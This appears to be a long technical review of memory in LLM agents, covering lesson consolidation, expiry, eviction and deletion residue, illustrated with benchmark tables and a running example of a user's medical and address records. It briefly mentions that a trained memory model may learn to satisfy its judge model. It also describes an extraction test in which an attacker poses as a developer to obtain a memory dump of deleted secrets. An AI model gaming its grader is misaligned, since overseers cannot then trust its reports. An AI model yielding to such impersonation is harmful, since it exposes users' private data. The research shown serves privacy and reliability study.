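
| GPT-5.4 on 33 puzzles, ten runs | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 |
| After one round of consolidation | 55.1% | 22 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

After one round, average accuracy had hardly changed, but the model failed 11 of the 33 puzzles on all ten attempts. If it normally solved a puzzle half the time, the chance of ten failures in a row would be only about 1 in 1,000. The published averages imply that it solved the other 22 puzzles about 83% of the time. The lessons apparently helped with the puzzles they fitted and stopped the model from solving the rest. By the tenth round, its accuracy on the puzzles it could still solve had fallen to about 64%.

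### Which part of the update does the damage

In a longer test, GPT-5.4 went through 400 puzzles with their solutions, updating its lessons after each one, and then attempted 50 unseen puzzles from the same families. Zhang and colleagues varied what the model could see or change during an update.

| What the agent keeps and how it updates | Correct on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6% |
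| Rewrites existing lessons (the default) | 43.2% |
| Only adds lessons, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons but never rewrites them | 64.0% |
| Only adds lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keeps the raw solutions and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

These figures don't clearly support the paper's claim that rewriting in place is the most damaging single step. Banning rewrites alone gained 6.8 points, which is no more than the standard deviation of the default result across ten runs. Hiding the earlier lessons gained another 20 points. A flawed lesson that the model can see apparently influences the next one it writes, and the effect accumulates over 400 updates. With eight puzzles per update, and so only 50 updates, hiding the earlier lessons didn't help and may have hurt slightly.

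An agent that could delete whole lessons did better than one that could only add them, when both could see the earlier lessons. Unlike a deleted lesson, a badly rewritten one stays in the store and can mislead the agent.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap, from 70.0% to 76.6%, to information lost when the model first writes a lesson. But most of the gap may instead come from code being a better guide than prose for writing code. The raw solutions were program code, whereas the lessons were prose, and raw solutions written out in prose scored only 70.4%.

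Larger batches also helped. The default method reached 43.2% with one puzzle per update, 47.8% with eight, and 59.0% with 32. Batches of 32 reduce the number of updates for the 400 puzzles from 400 to about 13. The compounding formula predicts that fewer updates will help, though with p = 0.98 it predicts a much larger effect than this. A larger batch also helps the model group related puzzles.

### Stronger models and other explanations

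A rigid update procedure could have caused these results, so Zhang and colleagues also let OpenCode, a general coding agent, freely inspect, revise and delete its memory. They ran it with four models at their highest reasoning settings and tested each on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score during the run | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
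| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first, reached their best score within 128 steps, and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 ended eight points above its score without memory, although according to the paper's caption every model ended at or below that score. The decline is partly a result of measuring from each model's best score, because the best of several noisy scores will usually be higher than the last one. GPT-5.5's drop of 12 points is only six puzzles, but the drops of 22 points for GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are much harder to attribute to chance.

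The same comparison of peak and final scores covered seven published memory systems, including Mem0, Letta and LangMem. Each finished below its peak in at least one setting. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the drops ranged from 6 to 21 points with GPT-5.4-mini but were at most 7.6 points with Claude Sonnet 5. A better model may reduce the problem, but the pattern was less consistent on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps. There, Mem0 lost 6 points with GPT-5.4-mini and 20 with Claude Sonnet 5.

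Two further tests make other causes less likely. Padding the prompt with unrelated puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by less than four points, so a long context alone doesn't explain the decline. An automatic search for a better prompt raised accuracy with damaged lessons from 47.9% to 66.3%. But the prompt it found limited the influence of those lessons, without repairing them, by telling the model to treat remembered strategies as tentative hints and to ignore them if they conflicted with its own reasoning.

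### How individual lessons go wrong

Zhang and colleagues identify three faults in the lessons themselves: wrong grouping, lost conditions of use, and overfitting.

Wrong grouping merges experiences that follow different rules. It is like wrongly deciding that two memories state the same fact, except that it merges whole experiences. After ten passes through the 19 puzzles, which came from all six families, GPT-5.4 had one lesson left, which was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase everything outside it, and hollow out whatever is inside. It then tried a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour. With the lesson in memory, its program looked for a frame and failed on all ten test grids. Without memory, the same model wrote a short program that passed all ten.

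The model can tell the families apart if it sees enough examples. When it was free to keep raw examples, it stored some from every family, but only after seeing 568 examples. An agent that must consolidate after every eight examples has to group them long before it has seen that many.

A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it applies. In ALFWorld, one of the six kinds of task is to examine an object under a lamp. After 200 updates by GPT-5-nano, a small model, 21 of the 38 lessons in memory opened with advice to always light the target with the desk lamp, although only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved a lamp. The memory no longer included the useful lesson that an agent can cool an object with the fridge or clean it at the sink without first putting it inside. The smallest of the three models that used this memory completed 35 tasks after 20 updates but 15 after 200, the same number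 it completed with no memory.

One such lesson can sharply lower an agent's success rate. A memory built from 128 perfect WebShop purchases included the advice to keep turning to the next page of results until a suitable item appears, with no indication of when to stop. Deleting only this lesson raised GPT-5.4-mini's completed purchases from 7 to 14 out of 50 and cut its page turns from 421 to 181. GPT-5-mini went from 18 purchases to 23. These are single runs, but the change in behaviour is large.

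Overfitting is the opposite fault, in which a lesson keeps too many details of the cases it came from. A memory for simulated science experiments contained a rule about testing "unknown substance B" in a circuit before sorting it, which doesn't help when the unknown substance has another name. In the grid puzzles, after repeated consolidation from a single family of puzzles, performance stayed stable on exact repeats but collapsed on simple variations.

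A rewritten lesson can also keep a score that belongs to its earlier versions. ExpeL, another system that learns from experience, counts votes for each of its rules. Editing a rule adds a vote and never resets the count. Over one run, its top rule changed from specific advice about examining one object with another into the empty advice to prioritise actions that advance the current subgoal. The empty version had 99 votes, many of them for earlier rules that it had replaced.

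### When lessons beat the original records

Abstraction still has advantages, and some appear in the same paper. On 100 AppWorld tasks, Qwen3.5-27B completed 76% with lessons from a system called ACE, which had access to correct answers in this case, and 73% with the best selection of logs. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% with lessons ACE produced without access to correct answers, and 70% with the best selection of logs. These differences of three or four tasks could be chance. But with the full set of logs, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed only 66%, slightly less than the 68% it completed with no memory, so keeping everything is not always better.

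In most of the other comparisons, agents did better with logs than with lessons. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, completed up to 92% of ALFWorld tasks with logs and at most 85% with lessons. The logs were model-written summaries of single attempts rather than raw records, while the lessons were merged across many attempts. The results therefore support leaving the summaries unmerged more than they support storing every word.

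*PlugMem* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for abstraction. The system extracts facts and procedures from each experience and links each one to its source. When a question arrives, the system retrieves the relevant entries and a model condenses them for the agent. The table shows its results on LongMemEval, the test of long-term chat memory.

| What the answering model receives | Correct answers | Average tokens |
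|---|---|---|
| The entire history | 62.4% | 107,000 |
| Raw passages found by search | 63.6% | 3,743 |
| PlugMem without extraction | 62.8% | 311 |
| PlugMem without condensing | 72.4% | 9,479 |
| PlugMem | 75.1% | 363 |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from extraction, and most of the reduction in tokens from condensing. Extraction also raised the share of exact answers from 51.4% to 61.4% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

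This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' findings. The main PlugMem benchmarks chiefly test adding and retrieving entries, which Yang, Chen and colleagues treat as separate from updating and deleting them. The results in the table are therefore evidence for extracting knowledge once and keeping its source, but they don't show that the knowledge would survive 50 rewrites.

Keeping everything also has practical limits. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that raw histories grow without end and are hard to combine into something an agent can use in a new situation. Even their best lesson-writing method, which hid earlier lessons from the model, grew too large. With batches of eight, it accumulated nearly five times as many entries as the version that showed earlier lessons, because the model couldn't recognise duplicates, and it eventually overflowed the context window. The raw solutions in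 their puzzle test were correct by design, whereas an agent's own records include mistakes, which Xiong and colleagues found it tends to copy.

### Keeping raw records alongside the lessons

Zhang and colleagues recommend that agents keep raw records as evidence and consolidate selectively. To test this, they let agents choose whether to keep, delete or consolidate each experience. The agents mostly kept raw records and wrote few lessons. According to the abstract, they were twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate every time.

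The paper's ten-run results are less encouraging, because letting agents choose whether to consolidate did not reliably help. After 400 puzzles, agents with a choice scored 49.0% when they updated after every puzzle, against 43.2% for those forced to consolidate. But they scored lower than the forced agents when they updated in batches of eight (39.8% against 47.8%) or 32 (55.4% against 59.0%).

What the model reads when solving a new puzzle seems to matter more. In a separate test of the two stores, raw records alone produced nearly all of the improvement, while lessons alone never did better than no memory. Using both added a few points.

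A sensible design would keep the raw records, track which records each lesson came from, and rebuild a doubtful lesson from those records instead of editing it again.

### Checking a merge before accepting it

Before *MEMOIR* replaces any records, it uses three differently worded prompts to have a judge model check whether the merged text preserves the facts, whether it could still answer future questions, and whether it omits or contradicts anything. At least two of the three verdicts must be that nothing was lost, or all three if any of the original records has often helped with earlier answers. The merged text must also be at least 10% shorter than its sources.

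The test used ten long conversations from LoCoMo. Models from a different family then audited 100 merges made with the check and 100 made without it.

| | Merges with a loss | Answerable questions lost, of 1,120 | Reduction in active store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the check | 18 of 100 | 24 | 1.55% |
| With the check | 0 of 100 | 3 | 1.42% |

The check prevented most of the damage and barely reduced compression. Merging saves little space with or without it because these conversations contain little repetition. A more aggressive policy that merged and pruned without checks reduced the store by 7.15%, but 385 of its 615 operations destroyed information.

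After no losses in 100 merges, *MEMOIR* gives 2.95% as the upper limit on the true loss rate, because at that rate there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none. A record would then have a 22% chance of getting through 50 merges undamaged, again assuming independent losses. At the 18% loss rate found without the check, it would have a 37% chance of getting through five. The audit covered individual merges, so it doesn't show what happens to a record that the system merges repeatedly.

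*MEMOIR* also archives the originals so that an operator can reverse a merge. Merging therefore reduces the number of records that recall searches, but not total storage. Somebody also has to notice the loss before reversing it, which is difficult because a merged record reads just as fluently without the missing detail.

### Training a model to make better updates

The check in *MEMOIR* rejects bad merges after a model has written them. Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMEM*, instead train the model to write better ones. They distinguish three kinds of error, with examples from earlier memory agents:

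- Omission leaves out important information. One agent dropped the dates of a split and a later reunification.
- Corruption damages a correct fact. One agent placed Voltaire in the 17th century, although the source associated him with the 18th.
- Hallucination adds a claim without support. One agent stored a statement about a John W. Ingram that appeared neither in the source nor in its existing memory.

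Rewarding an agent only for correct final answers gives it little guidance about these errors. A wrong answer doesn't show which step failed, and the agent may still answer correctly after damaging facts that nobody has asked about yet. *TRUSTMEM* therefore uses a second language model to check every update. This verifier receives the new text, the proposed changes and the affected records, and scores the update between 0 and 1.

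During training, the agent writes several updates for the same text and memory. If the best and worst scores are far enough apart, training makes the agent more likely to produce the best update and less likely to produce the worst. Training also rewards correct final answers and a compact memory, because the agent could otherwise avoid omissions by copying everything.

Yang, Paul and colleagues report 40.1% fewer omissions, 79.1% fewer corruptions and 50.0% fewer hallucinations than the strongest competing system for each type of error. At least part of the improvement is probably real, because their model also improved extraction by 12.14 F1 points on *HaluMem*, a benchmark with its own list of facts to capture. Some of it might still come from the model learning to satisfy the judge model whose verdicts it was trained on.

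Omissions, the errors that cause details to be lost over repeated rewrites, fell the least. If the loss per rewrite in the earlier illustration fell by 40.1%, from 2% to about 1.2%, a detail's chance of surviving 50 rewrites would rise from 36% to 55%.

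## Expiry, and records that lapse too early or too late

Merging retires an outdated record when a newer one replaces it. But r2 ("Ana is in Berlin this week") goes out of date without a newer record to replace it, since people don't usually tell an assistant that they are home again. Expiry removes such records by a rule that needs no new information. The same rule can remove r4, the record of Ana's epilepsy medicine, which the assistant rarely needs but which would be dangerous to lose.

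### Four ways for a record to lapse

| Kind of expiry | Trigger | Usual effect on the record | Can the system undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-live (TTL) | The record reaches a set age | Erased | Only from a backup or within a recovery period |
| Stated end date | The date passes | Retired | Yes, by changing the date |
| Decay by disuse | The agent hasn't recalled the record for some time | Ranked lower, later retired or erased | Yes, until erasure |
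| Eviction | The store exceeds a size limit | Erased or moved to an archive | Only if there is an archive |

Hu and colleagues note that many memory systems avoid deleting records unless storage cost is critical, and for a personal assistant it rarely is. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026), which describes a memory system with built-in forgetting, estimates about 3 kilobytes per embedding, so the embeddings of 10,000 records need roughly 30 megabytes. An assistant therefore usually has room to retire a record instead of erasing it, although privacy law can require erasure.

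A stated end date suits r2 best because it comes from the record itself. The system has to turn "this week" into a date when it stores the message, while it still knows when Ana wrote it. r4 has no end date, so a TTL for it would be a guess.

### Decay by disuse

MemoryBank, a memory system that Zhong and colleagues published in 2024, took its forgetting rule from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who studied in the 1880s how quickly people lose what they have learned. The rule gives each record a retention value R:

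R = e^(−t/S)

t is the number of days since the last recall, and S is the record's strength, which rises each time the agent recalls the record. After three days, R is 0.05 for a record with S = 1 and 0.55 for one with S = 5.

*SuperLocalMemory V3.3* uses the same curve and counts a record as active while R is above 0.8 and as forgotten once R falls to 0.05. With t in days, a record with S = 1 is forgotten after three days and one with S = 5 after 15. In this system, S also depends on the record's importance, emotional weight and number of confirmations.

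The curve describes human memory, but a stored record doesn't fade by itself. A designer who uses the curve assumes that an unused record is no longer needed. That assumption is wrong for r4, because Ana may mention her medicine once and the assistant may next need the record a year later, when she asks which hay fever tablets she can take. S would have to be about 122 for R to stay above 0.05 that long.

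The rule also fails for r2, which it keeps too long. Suppose S starts at 1 and each recall adds 1. If Ana asks for a restaurant in Berlin on each of seven days, S reaches 8, and the record survives for 24 days after the last request. The assistant could still recommend Berlin restaurants three weeks after she gets home.

### What products let developers set

Redis' *Memory Lifecycle Management*, the documentation for an open memory server, lists several deletion rules. A developer can delete records over a set age, records the agent hasn't used for a set time, or all but a fixed number of the most recently used ones. An example policy combines the first two rules, deleting records that are more than 30 days old and have gone unused for more than seven days. It also deletes every record after 360 days.

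Under that policy, r4 would disappear in early July, a month after Ana mentioned her medicine, unless the agent had recalled it within the previous week. The documentation's sample policy for personal assistants has longer limits, a year for age and three months for disuse. But it would keep r2 for months after the trip, so no single pair of limits works for both records.

Developers can therefore restrict a rule to certain types of record, or "pin" a record to protect it from deletion. Redis gives a peanut allergy as an example of something to pin. Pinning would also protect r4, if somebody or something recognises it as critical when the system stores it. Because these rules delete records outright, the documentation suggests considering a recovery period.

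SurrealDB's *Supersession, decay, and forget* describes a different approach, in which records decay at different speeds depending on their category. Context fades quickly, knowledge more slowly, and facts about a person's identity hardly at all. A record that contributes to a successful retrieval can regain importance, and a faded record leaves the active set but is not destroyed. An early lapse can therefore be repaired, but the initial category matters a great deal, because if the system files r4 as context, it will fade as quickly as a remark about last week's meeting.

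Google's Memory Bank and Mem0 also support expiry dates, but somebody still has to choose them.

### Choosing a lifetime

Suppose that facts of a certain kind change at a constant rate λ, so that they last 1/λ on average. A fact of age t then still holds with probability e^(−λt). If the agent should recall a record only while it is at least 80% likely to hold, the longest acceptable age is

t = −ln(0.8)/λ = 0.223/λ

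This gives about 11 months for a fact that lasts four years on average, such as a home address, and 1.6 days for one that lasts a week on average. Both are much shorter than the average lifetime because many facts change well before then.

The 80% threshold should depend on how harmful each error is. Let H be the harm from using an outdated record and L the harm from missing a valid one. If the record is still valid with probability p, the average harm is (1 − p)H from keeping it and pL from dropping it. Keeping it is better when p is above H/(H + L). A threshold of 80% makes sense if using an outdated record is four times as harmful as missing a valid one.

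For r4, missing a valid record is probably the more harmful error. If it is 20 times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 5%, and the record of a prescription that lasts four years on average would stay in use for 12 years. That is too long to rely on a medicine record without checking, since advice based on an old prescription can also do harm. A better rule would have the assistant keep r4 but ask Ana after a year or so whether she still takes the medicine.

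The constant rate is a poor assumption for many facts. Someone who has just signed a one-year lease is unlikely to move in the second month and much more likely to move in the twelfth. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more flexible alternative, the Weibull curve e^(−(t/η)^κ). The scale η sets how long decay takes, and the shape κ sets whether it comes early or late. With κ = 1, the curve is the exponential one above. With η at seven days, raising κ from 1 to 4 keeps the curve above 80% for 4.8 days instead of 1.6, which fits a week's trip much better. However, the paper's version measures time from the last successful retrieval, so it has the same problem with rarely used facts as MemoryBank's rule.

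Each record's rate also has to be estimated, and Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026), in *Caching for the Future*, use a language model to do this. When the system stores a record, the model assigns it to one of four types and estimates its perishability π, between 0 and 1, and its useful period τ. The record's value then falls as e^(−πt/τ), so π/τ replaces λ. If the model's reply is unusable, the system uses keywords instead, and a word such as "today" sets π to 0.9. *Caching for the Future* warns that a wrong label could cause the system to silently drop medical, financial or safety-critical information, and it recommends an explicit retention policy for such records.

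In a test with 1,320 questions, this decay raised the share of correct answers from 35.8% to 37.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With or without decay, the system returned the best-matching record as its answer. A language model that answered from ordinary search results got 62.7% right, and 67.2% when its prompt included the age of each record and an explanation that some kinds of fact expire faster. Showing the model how old a record is may therefore be more useful than using a formula to lower the record's rank. Adding years to the statements similarly helped in Murshed's StaleBench.

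### When one event ends another fact

Even a well-chosen lifetime cannot account for unforeseen events. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether agents notice when something a user says invalidates an older memory without openly contradicting it. In one example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg.

The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, each hidden in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, the old and new statements concern the same fact, as when somebody who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a flat in Portland. In the other half, the change affects a linked fact, as the broken leg affects the commute. Each scenario comes with three requests:

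- The direct question asks whether the old fact still holds.
- The false-premise request takes the old fact for granted, for example by asking for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- The new task mentions neither statement but depends on the change, such as a request for this week's commute plan.

The table gives the share of correct responses, with same-fact scenarios before the slash and linked-fact scenarios after it.

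| System | Direct question | False premise | New task | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| Mem0 | 17% / 3.5% | 1% / 0% | 22% / 6.5% | 8.3% |
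| CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

The first four rows show language models that received the chat history in their context, though GPT-4o-mini needed a shortened version. The last three show memory systems that all run on GPT-4o-mini, so the fair comparison is with its row. The newest models tested date from early 2026, and current ones may well score higher.

False premises caused the most failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always recognised outdated facts of the first kind when asked about them, yet it accepted them in 70% of the requests that assumed they were still true. This matters because people often build assumptions into their requests. If Ana asks for a bike maintenance plan out of habit, an assistant may still write one even if its memory includes her broken leg.

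Nearly every system also did worse on linked facts. A system has to infer that a broken leg rules out cycling, and a search for memories about commuting may not return the injury.

But failed searches explain only some of the errors. For the direct and false-premise requests, LightMem retrieved the new statement 77.5% of the time. Even when it did, it failed on 56.1% of the direct questions and 99.0% of the false-premise requests. The problem began when LightMem stored the new statement. Its search found the related old memory in 60.5% of cases, but it classified only 3.3% of these old memories as needing an update. Both the old and new memories then stayed in storage, and the old one usually ranked first when the request mentioned it.

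CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, makes this judgement when new information arrives. A language model reviews old memories about the same part of the user's life and about other parts that the change might affect. For each memory, the model keeps it, marks it stale, replaces it, or marks the current state as unknown. The agent may then rely only on memories that passed the review. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly through better answers to direct questions and false premises. On new tasks, GPT-4o-mini still scored well below Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a correct record doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it.

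All 400 scenarios contain a conflict, so the scores don't measure how often a system would discard a memory that is still true. Some of the expected inferences are also debatable. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the agent is expected to conclude that they no longer live there, but they might be on holiday. In another, the user has a broken leg, and the agent should suspend the memory of the cycling commute until the leg heals rather than erase it. When a change is uncertain or temporary, asking the user is safer than expiring the record.

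### Does forgetting improve an agent's answers?

Many papers on agent memory claim that forgetting improves performance because old records crowd out useful ones. The fairest test is to run the same system with and without its forgetting rule. Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026) did this in *Selective Forgetting* with a graph memory of 27,021 entries. They scored each entry by its age, its number of links, and how recently and how often the system had used it, then deleted the lowest-scoring 9.8%. In *What Should an Agent Forget?*, Li and Li (2026) kept every source record but hid facts that newer ones had replaced, unless the question was about the past.

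The table compares these results with the decay test above and with Xiong and colleagues' agent for hospital records. The tests differ, so only the two figures in each row are comparable.

| Study | What the agent stops using | Correct without forgetting | Correct with forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rusu and colleagues | Old, rarely used entries with few links | 30.0% | 28.4% |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Records past their estimated usefulness | 35.8% | 37.1% |
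| Xiong and colleagues | Examples that led to poor results | 38.9% | 42.7% |
| Li and Li | Facts that a newer one replaced | 60.3% | 93.6% |

Removing records for age or disuse made little difference. In Rusu and colleagues' test, it saved about a tenth of the storage with little or no loss of accuracy (the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 0.6). The clear gains came from rules that targeted wrong or outdated content. Forgetting therefore seems to help when it removes bad records, but there is little evidence that it helps to remove records just because they are old.

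Li and Li's result also doesn't depend on deletion, because the system keeps all its sources. When they stopped it from retrieving the facts it had set aside, accuracy fell by 2.6 to 9 points across three tests, which is a good argument for retiring records instead of erasing them. The figure in the table comes from only 78 questions, with GPT-5.6 Luna both answering and judging. The method also takes a lot of computation, because a model rereads the stored history for each question.

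Some positive results for forgetting have other possible explanations. *FadeMem* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines decay with merging and conflict resolution. Its least important records lose half their strength in about 5 or 11 days, depending on which layer of memory holds them. The system scored 29.4 on LoCoMo questions that combine several facts, compared with 28.4 for Mem0, and used 45% less storage. When Wei and colleagues removed other parts of the system one at a time, the score fell to 13.6 without merging. They report no version without decay, so the small lead over Mem0 may not come from forgetting at all. After 30 simulated days, the system had lost 17.9% of the critical facts about users, compared with 21.6% for Mem0.

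Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) limited a customer-service assistant's memory to 70% of its full size and deleted the records with the lowest importance scores. In *FSFM*, they report that the system removed all dangerous content and that average search time fell from 11.1 to 8.6 seconds. But the system kept only 70.4% of the records they had classed as important, while keeping 99.99% of those they had classed as low-quality. Deleting 30% of the records at random would have kept about as many important ones. They don't report whether the assistant's answers got better or worse.

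### What to drop when the store is full

When a store with a fixed limit is full, it usually evicts either the oldest record or the least recently used one. *Cooperative Memory Paging with Keyword Bookmarks for Long-Horizon LLM Conversations* (2026) compared these rules on synthetic conversations and on a second set, LoCoMo. Evicting the oldest material gave higher accuracy on the synthetic conversations (73.4% against 68.6%), but evicting the least recently used did better on LoCoMo (52.8% against 41.7%). The LoCoMo questions refer back to early parts of a conversation, which oldest-first eviction has already dropped. An ideal rule, given all future questions in advance, scored 8 to 14 points higher than the best practical one.

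Recent use can also be a poor guide to what an agent still needs. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) tested agents with room to store 16 answers on a task that drew unpredictably on their last 16. Evicting the oldest answer first never lost one that the agent still needed, whereas evicting the least recently used answer caused misses 21.2% of the time. A developer has to know how an agent will use its memory before choosing an eviction rule.

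More elaborate rules weigh several factors. Alqithami (2025), in *Forgetful but Faithful*, compared six policies in 300 simulation runs. A hybrid policy did best, with a combined score of about 0.91. It removes stale records, summarises similar ones, and then evicts the records with the lowest value per token. The score doesn't measure answer quality alone, because 30% of it rewards privacy and low cost, which favour deletion.

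Alqithami calculates a record's value as its estimated usefulness minus a penalty for sensitive content. This reduces the risk that the agent will reveal private details. But usefulness depends partly on how often and how recently the agent has used the record, so r4, which is both sensitive and rarely used, would be among the first records removed.

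## Forgetting on request, and what survives a deletion

Someone may want a record deleted before any expiry rule applies. Suppose in August Ana tells her assistant, "Please forget that I take medicine for epilepsy." The assistant has to find r4, delete it, and deal with everything that repeats or depends on it. Residue is whatever someone can still recover afterwards.

### From a request to a list of records

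Ana asks the system to forget a fact, but a store can only delete records, so the system has to work out which records to delete. With Mem0, an application can search for the topic and delete every match. Ameur and colleagues tried this on a store of 11 memories, which Mem0 had written from six messages containing three secrets. The search found three matching memories, and after their deletion no live memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in the files on disk. Mem0's history database keeps the text of deleted memories by design, and the delete command itself writes the old text there. In a run with 60 messages, Mem0 deleted 20 memories and left six secrets in that database.

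By August, r4 may have spread to many places:

| Where | What it may hold | What removal takes |
|---|---|---|
| r4 | Ana's own words | Deleting the row and clearing the database's free pages |
| The embedding of r4 | Numbers from which an attacker can largely reconstruct the text | Deleting the embedding and rebuilding the index file |
| The assistant's reply to r4 | The same fact, repeated | Deleting the reply together with the message |
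| s1 | The medicine, alongside Ana's address | Rewriting the summary from r1, r2 and r3 |
| A later record, such as "Check hay fever tablets against Ana's other medicine" | A strong hint | Lineage that connects it to r4 |
| Caches | Recent prompts and answers | Clearing them |
| Backups | All of the above | Deleting the backups or making them unreadable |
| Emails the assistant has sent | Anything it wrote in them | Nothing the system can do |

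Deleting a fact can also bring back an older one. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (Ramesh, 2026) tests a conversation in which a user reports a mortgage pre-approval of $350,000 and later updates it to $400,000. After Ramesh deleted the update and the assistant's reply to it, the assistant gave the amount as $350,000. That answer is correct if the memory should be as though the update never happened, but the amount is out of date.

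Ana's address raises the same problem. If she asks the assistant to forget r3 (Porto) and the system restores r1 (Lisbon), her parcels will go to her old address. Leaving r1 marked as superseded seems safer, although the mark reveals that she moved.

### Deleting along the lineage

Biringa, Yannul and colleagues (2026), in *Stashbird*, describe how to remove derived records once the system knows which message to delete. Their memory system stores conversations as episodes. From these it derives a graph of entities, such as people and places, and the relations between them. Each entity or relation x has a support set P(x), which lists the episodes it came from. To delete episode d, the system does the following:

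1. It finds every entity, relation and group summary that d affects.
2. It removes d from each support set, so that P(x) becomes P(x) \ {d}.
3. It deletes relations with no support left from both the graph and the search index, and keeps the others.
4. It deletes unsupported entities too, unless they still connect to surviving ones. In that case it clears their details and keeps them as bare connecting points.
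5. It deletes d and links the episodes before and after it.
6. It withdraws affected group summaries from search until it has regenerated them.

In Ana's case, the relation "Ana takes medicine for epilepsy" has the support set {r4}. Deleting r4 empties the set, so the relation is deleted too. The entity "Ana" stays because r1, r2 and r3 also support it.

If Ana had mentioned the medicine again in July, the relation would have a second supporting episode and would survive the deletion. That would be right if she had asked to delete a single message, but she asked the assistant to forget a fact. The search therefore has to find both messages before the lineage algorithm starts.

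Counting support works for a single fact, because each message that states the fact supports all of it, but not for a summary that takes different details from different messages. After r4 is deleted, s1 still has three sources, but its text still mentions the medicine until the system rewrites it. Stashbird therefore regenerates summaries instead of only updating their support.

Biringa and colleagues report that the system passed their checks in all 263 test deletions. They held the language model's judgements fixed, so the result shows that the bookkeeping works when the links are correct. In practice the links may be incomplete, because the model also reads a summary of the whole conversation and running notes about entities when it extracts relations, and a relation can include details from either. Stashbird saves both texts so that it can resume later, and its deletion algorithm has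 no step for cleaning them. A deleted detail could remain there and return to the graph with the next extraction. A bare connecting point that keeps its name can also leave sensitive information behind if the name is a diagnosis.

### What summaries keep after the original is gone

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a deleted secret an attacker can still get out of an agent. They planted statements such as "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in chat histories from LongMemEval. The system stored the messages and summaries of their key facts. After the deletion, the attacker, who could only talk to the agent, asked for the token directly, asked what the agent remembered about the user, and pretended to be a developer who needed a dump of the agent's memory.

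The researchers compared five ways of handling the deletion, including a control that deletes nothing. The figures below are for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, on 50 histories.

| Deletion mode | Original messages | Summaries | Secrets recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Unchanged | Unchanged | 21% |
| Original only | Secret removed, old embeddings kept | Unchanged | 21% |
| Rewrite | Secret removed, new embeddings | Written again from the cleaned messages | 0% |
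| Full purge | Secret removed, new embeddings | Secret removed, empty entries dropped | 0% |
| Redaction | A marker replaces the secret | A marker replaces the secret | 0% |

Deleting only the original messages did not reduce the share of secret tokens that could be recovered. The second row shows 21%, the same as the control. The figure is low because the model had already left most of the tokens out when it wrote the summaries. GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same result, with 22% recovered after only the originals were deleted.

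The three modes that reached the summaries worked equally well here, but they would handle r4 differently. Redaction takes little compute but could leave "Ana takes medicine for [removed]", which still reveals a health condition. Rewriting s1 from r1, r2 and r3 avoids this but requires another model call.

Chen and colleagues also tested how much the agent reveals before any deletion. With Gemma and raw records, recalling six records instead of one raised the share of the user's questions answered correctly from 46% to 66%, but the share of secrets an attacker could extract also rose, from 47% to about 90%. Storing key facts instead of raw messages cut average extraction from 73% to 29% and lowered correct answers only from 57% to 52%. With summaries, recalling more records no longer raised the extraction rate.

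Summarising may protect privacy less than this suggests, because the planted secrets were random strings. A model that summarises key personal facts is much more likely to keep a medical condition than a session token, so Ana's epilepsy would probably get less protection. In Ameur and colleagues' tests, the secrets were everyday details such as door codes, and a model with 7 billion parameters copied 60 of 71 into derived records.

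The zeros in the table may also understate what survives a deletion, because the test checked only for the exact string and would miss a paraphrase such as "Ana has seizures". It didn't cover what an attacker could learn from embeddings or caches either.

### Comparing an agent that forgot with one that never knew

An agent that gives the right answer after a deletion may have guessed it. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by testing agents in pairs. One agent receives a message containing a secret code, writes a summary, and then loses the original message. The other goes through the same steps with a neutral message. Both use the same model and the same background records, so any difference in how often they produce the code must come from the deleted message.

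The main test used Qwen2.5-7B and two sets of 200 fictional profiles. When asked a single question of the form "What is my …?", agents that had seen the code gave it in 68% of cases in one set and 64% in the other, while agents that had not seen it never gave it.

The summary in this test was all the records joined together word for word, so the complete code was usually still in the prompt. The two-thirds figure therefore mostly measures how reliably a small model repeats what it has just read, and is weak evidence of how often ordinary summaries retain a secret. Saleh and colleagues present this setup as a controlled case and don't claim that it represents commercial systems.

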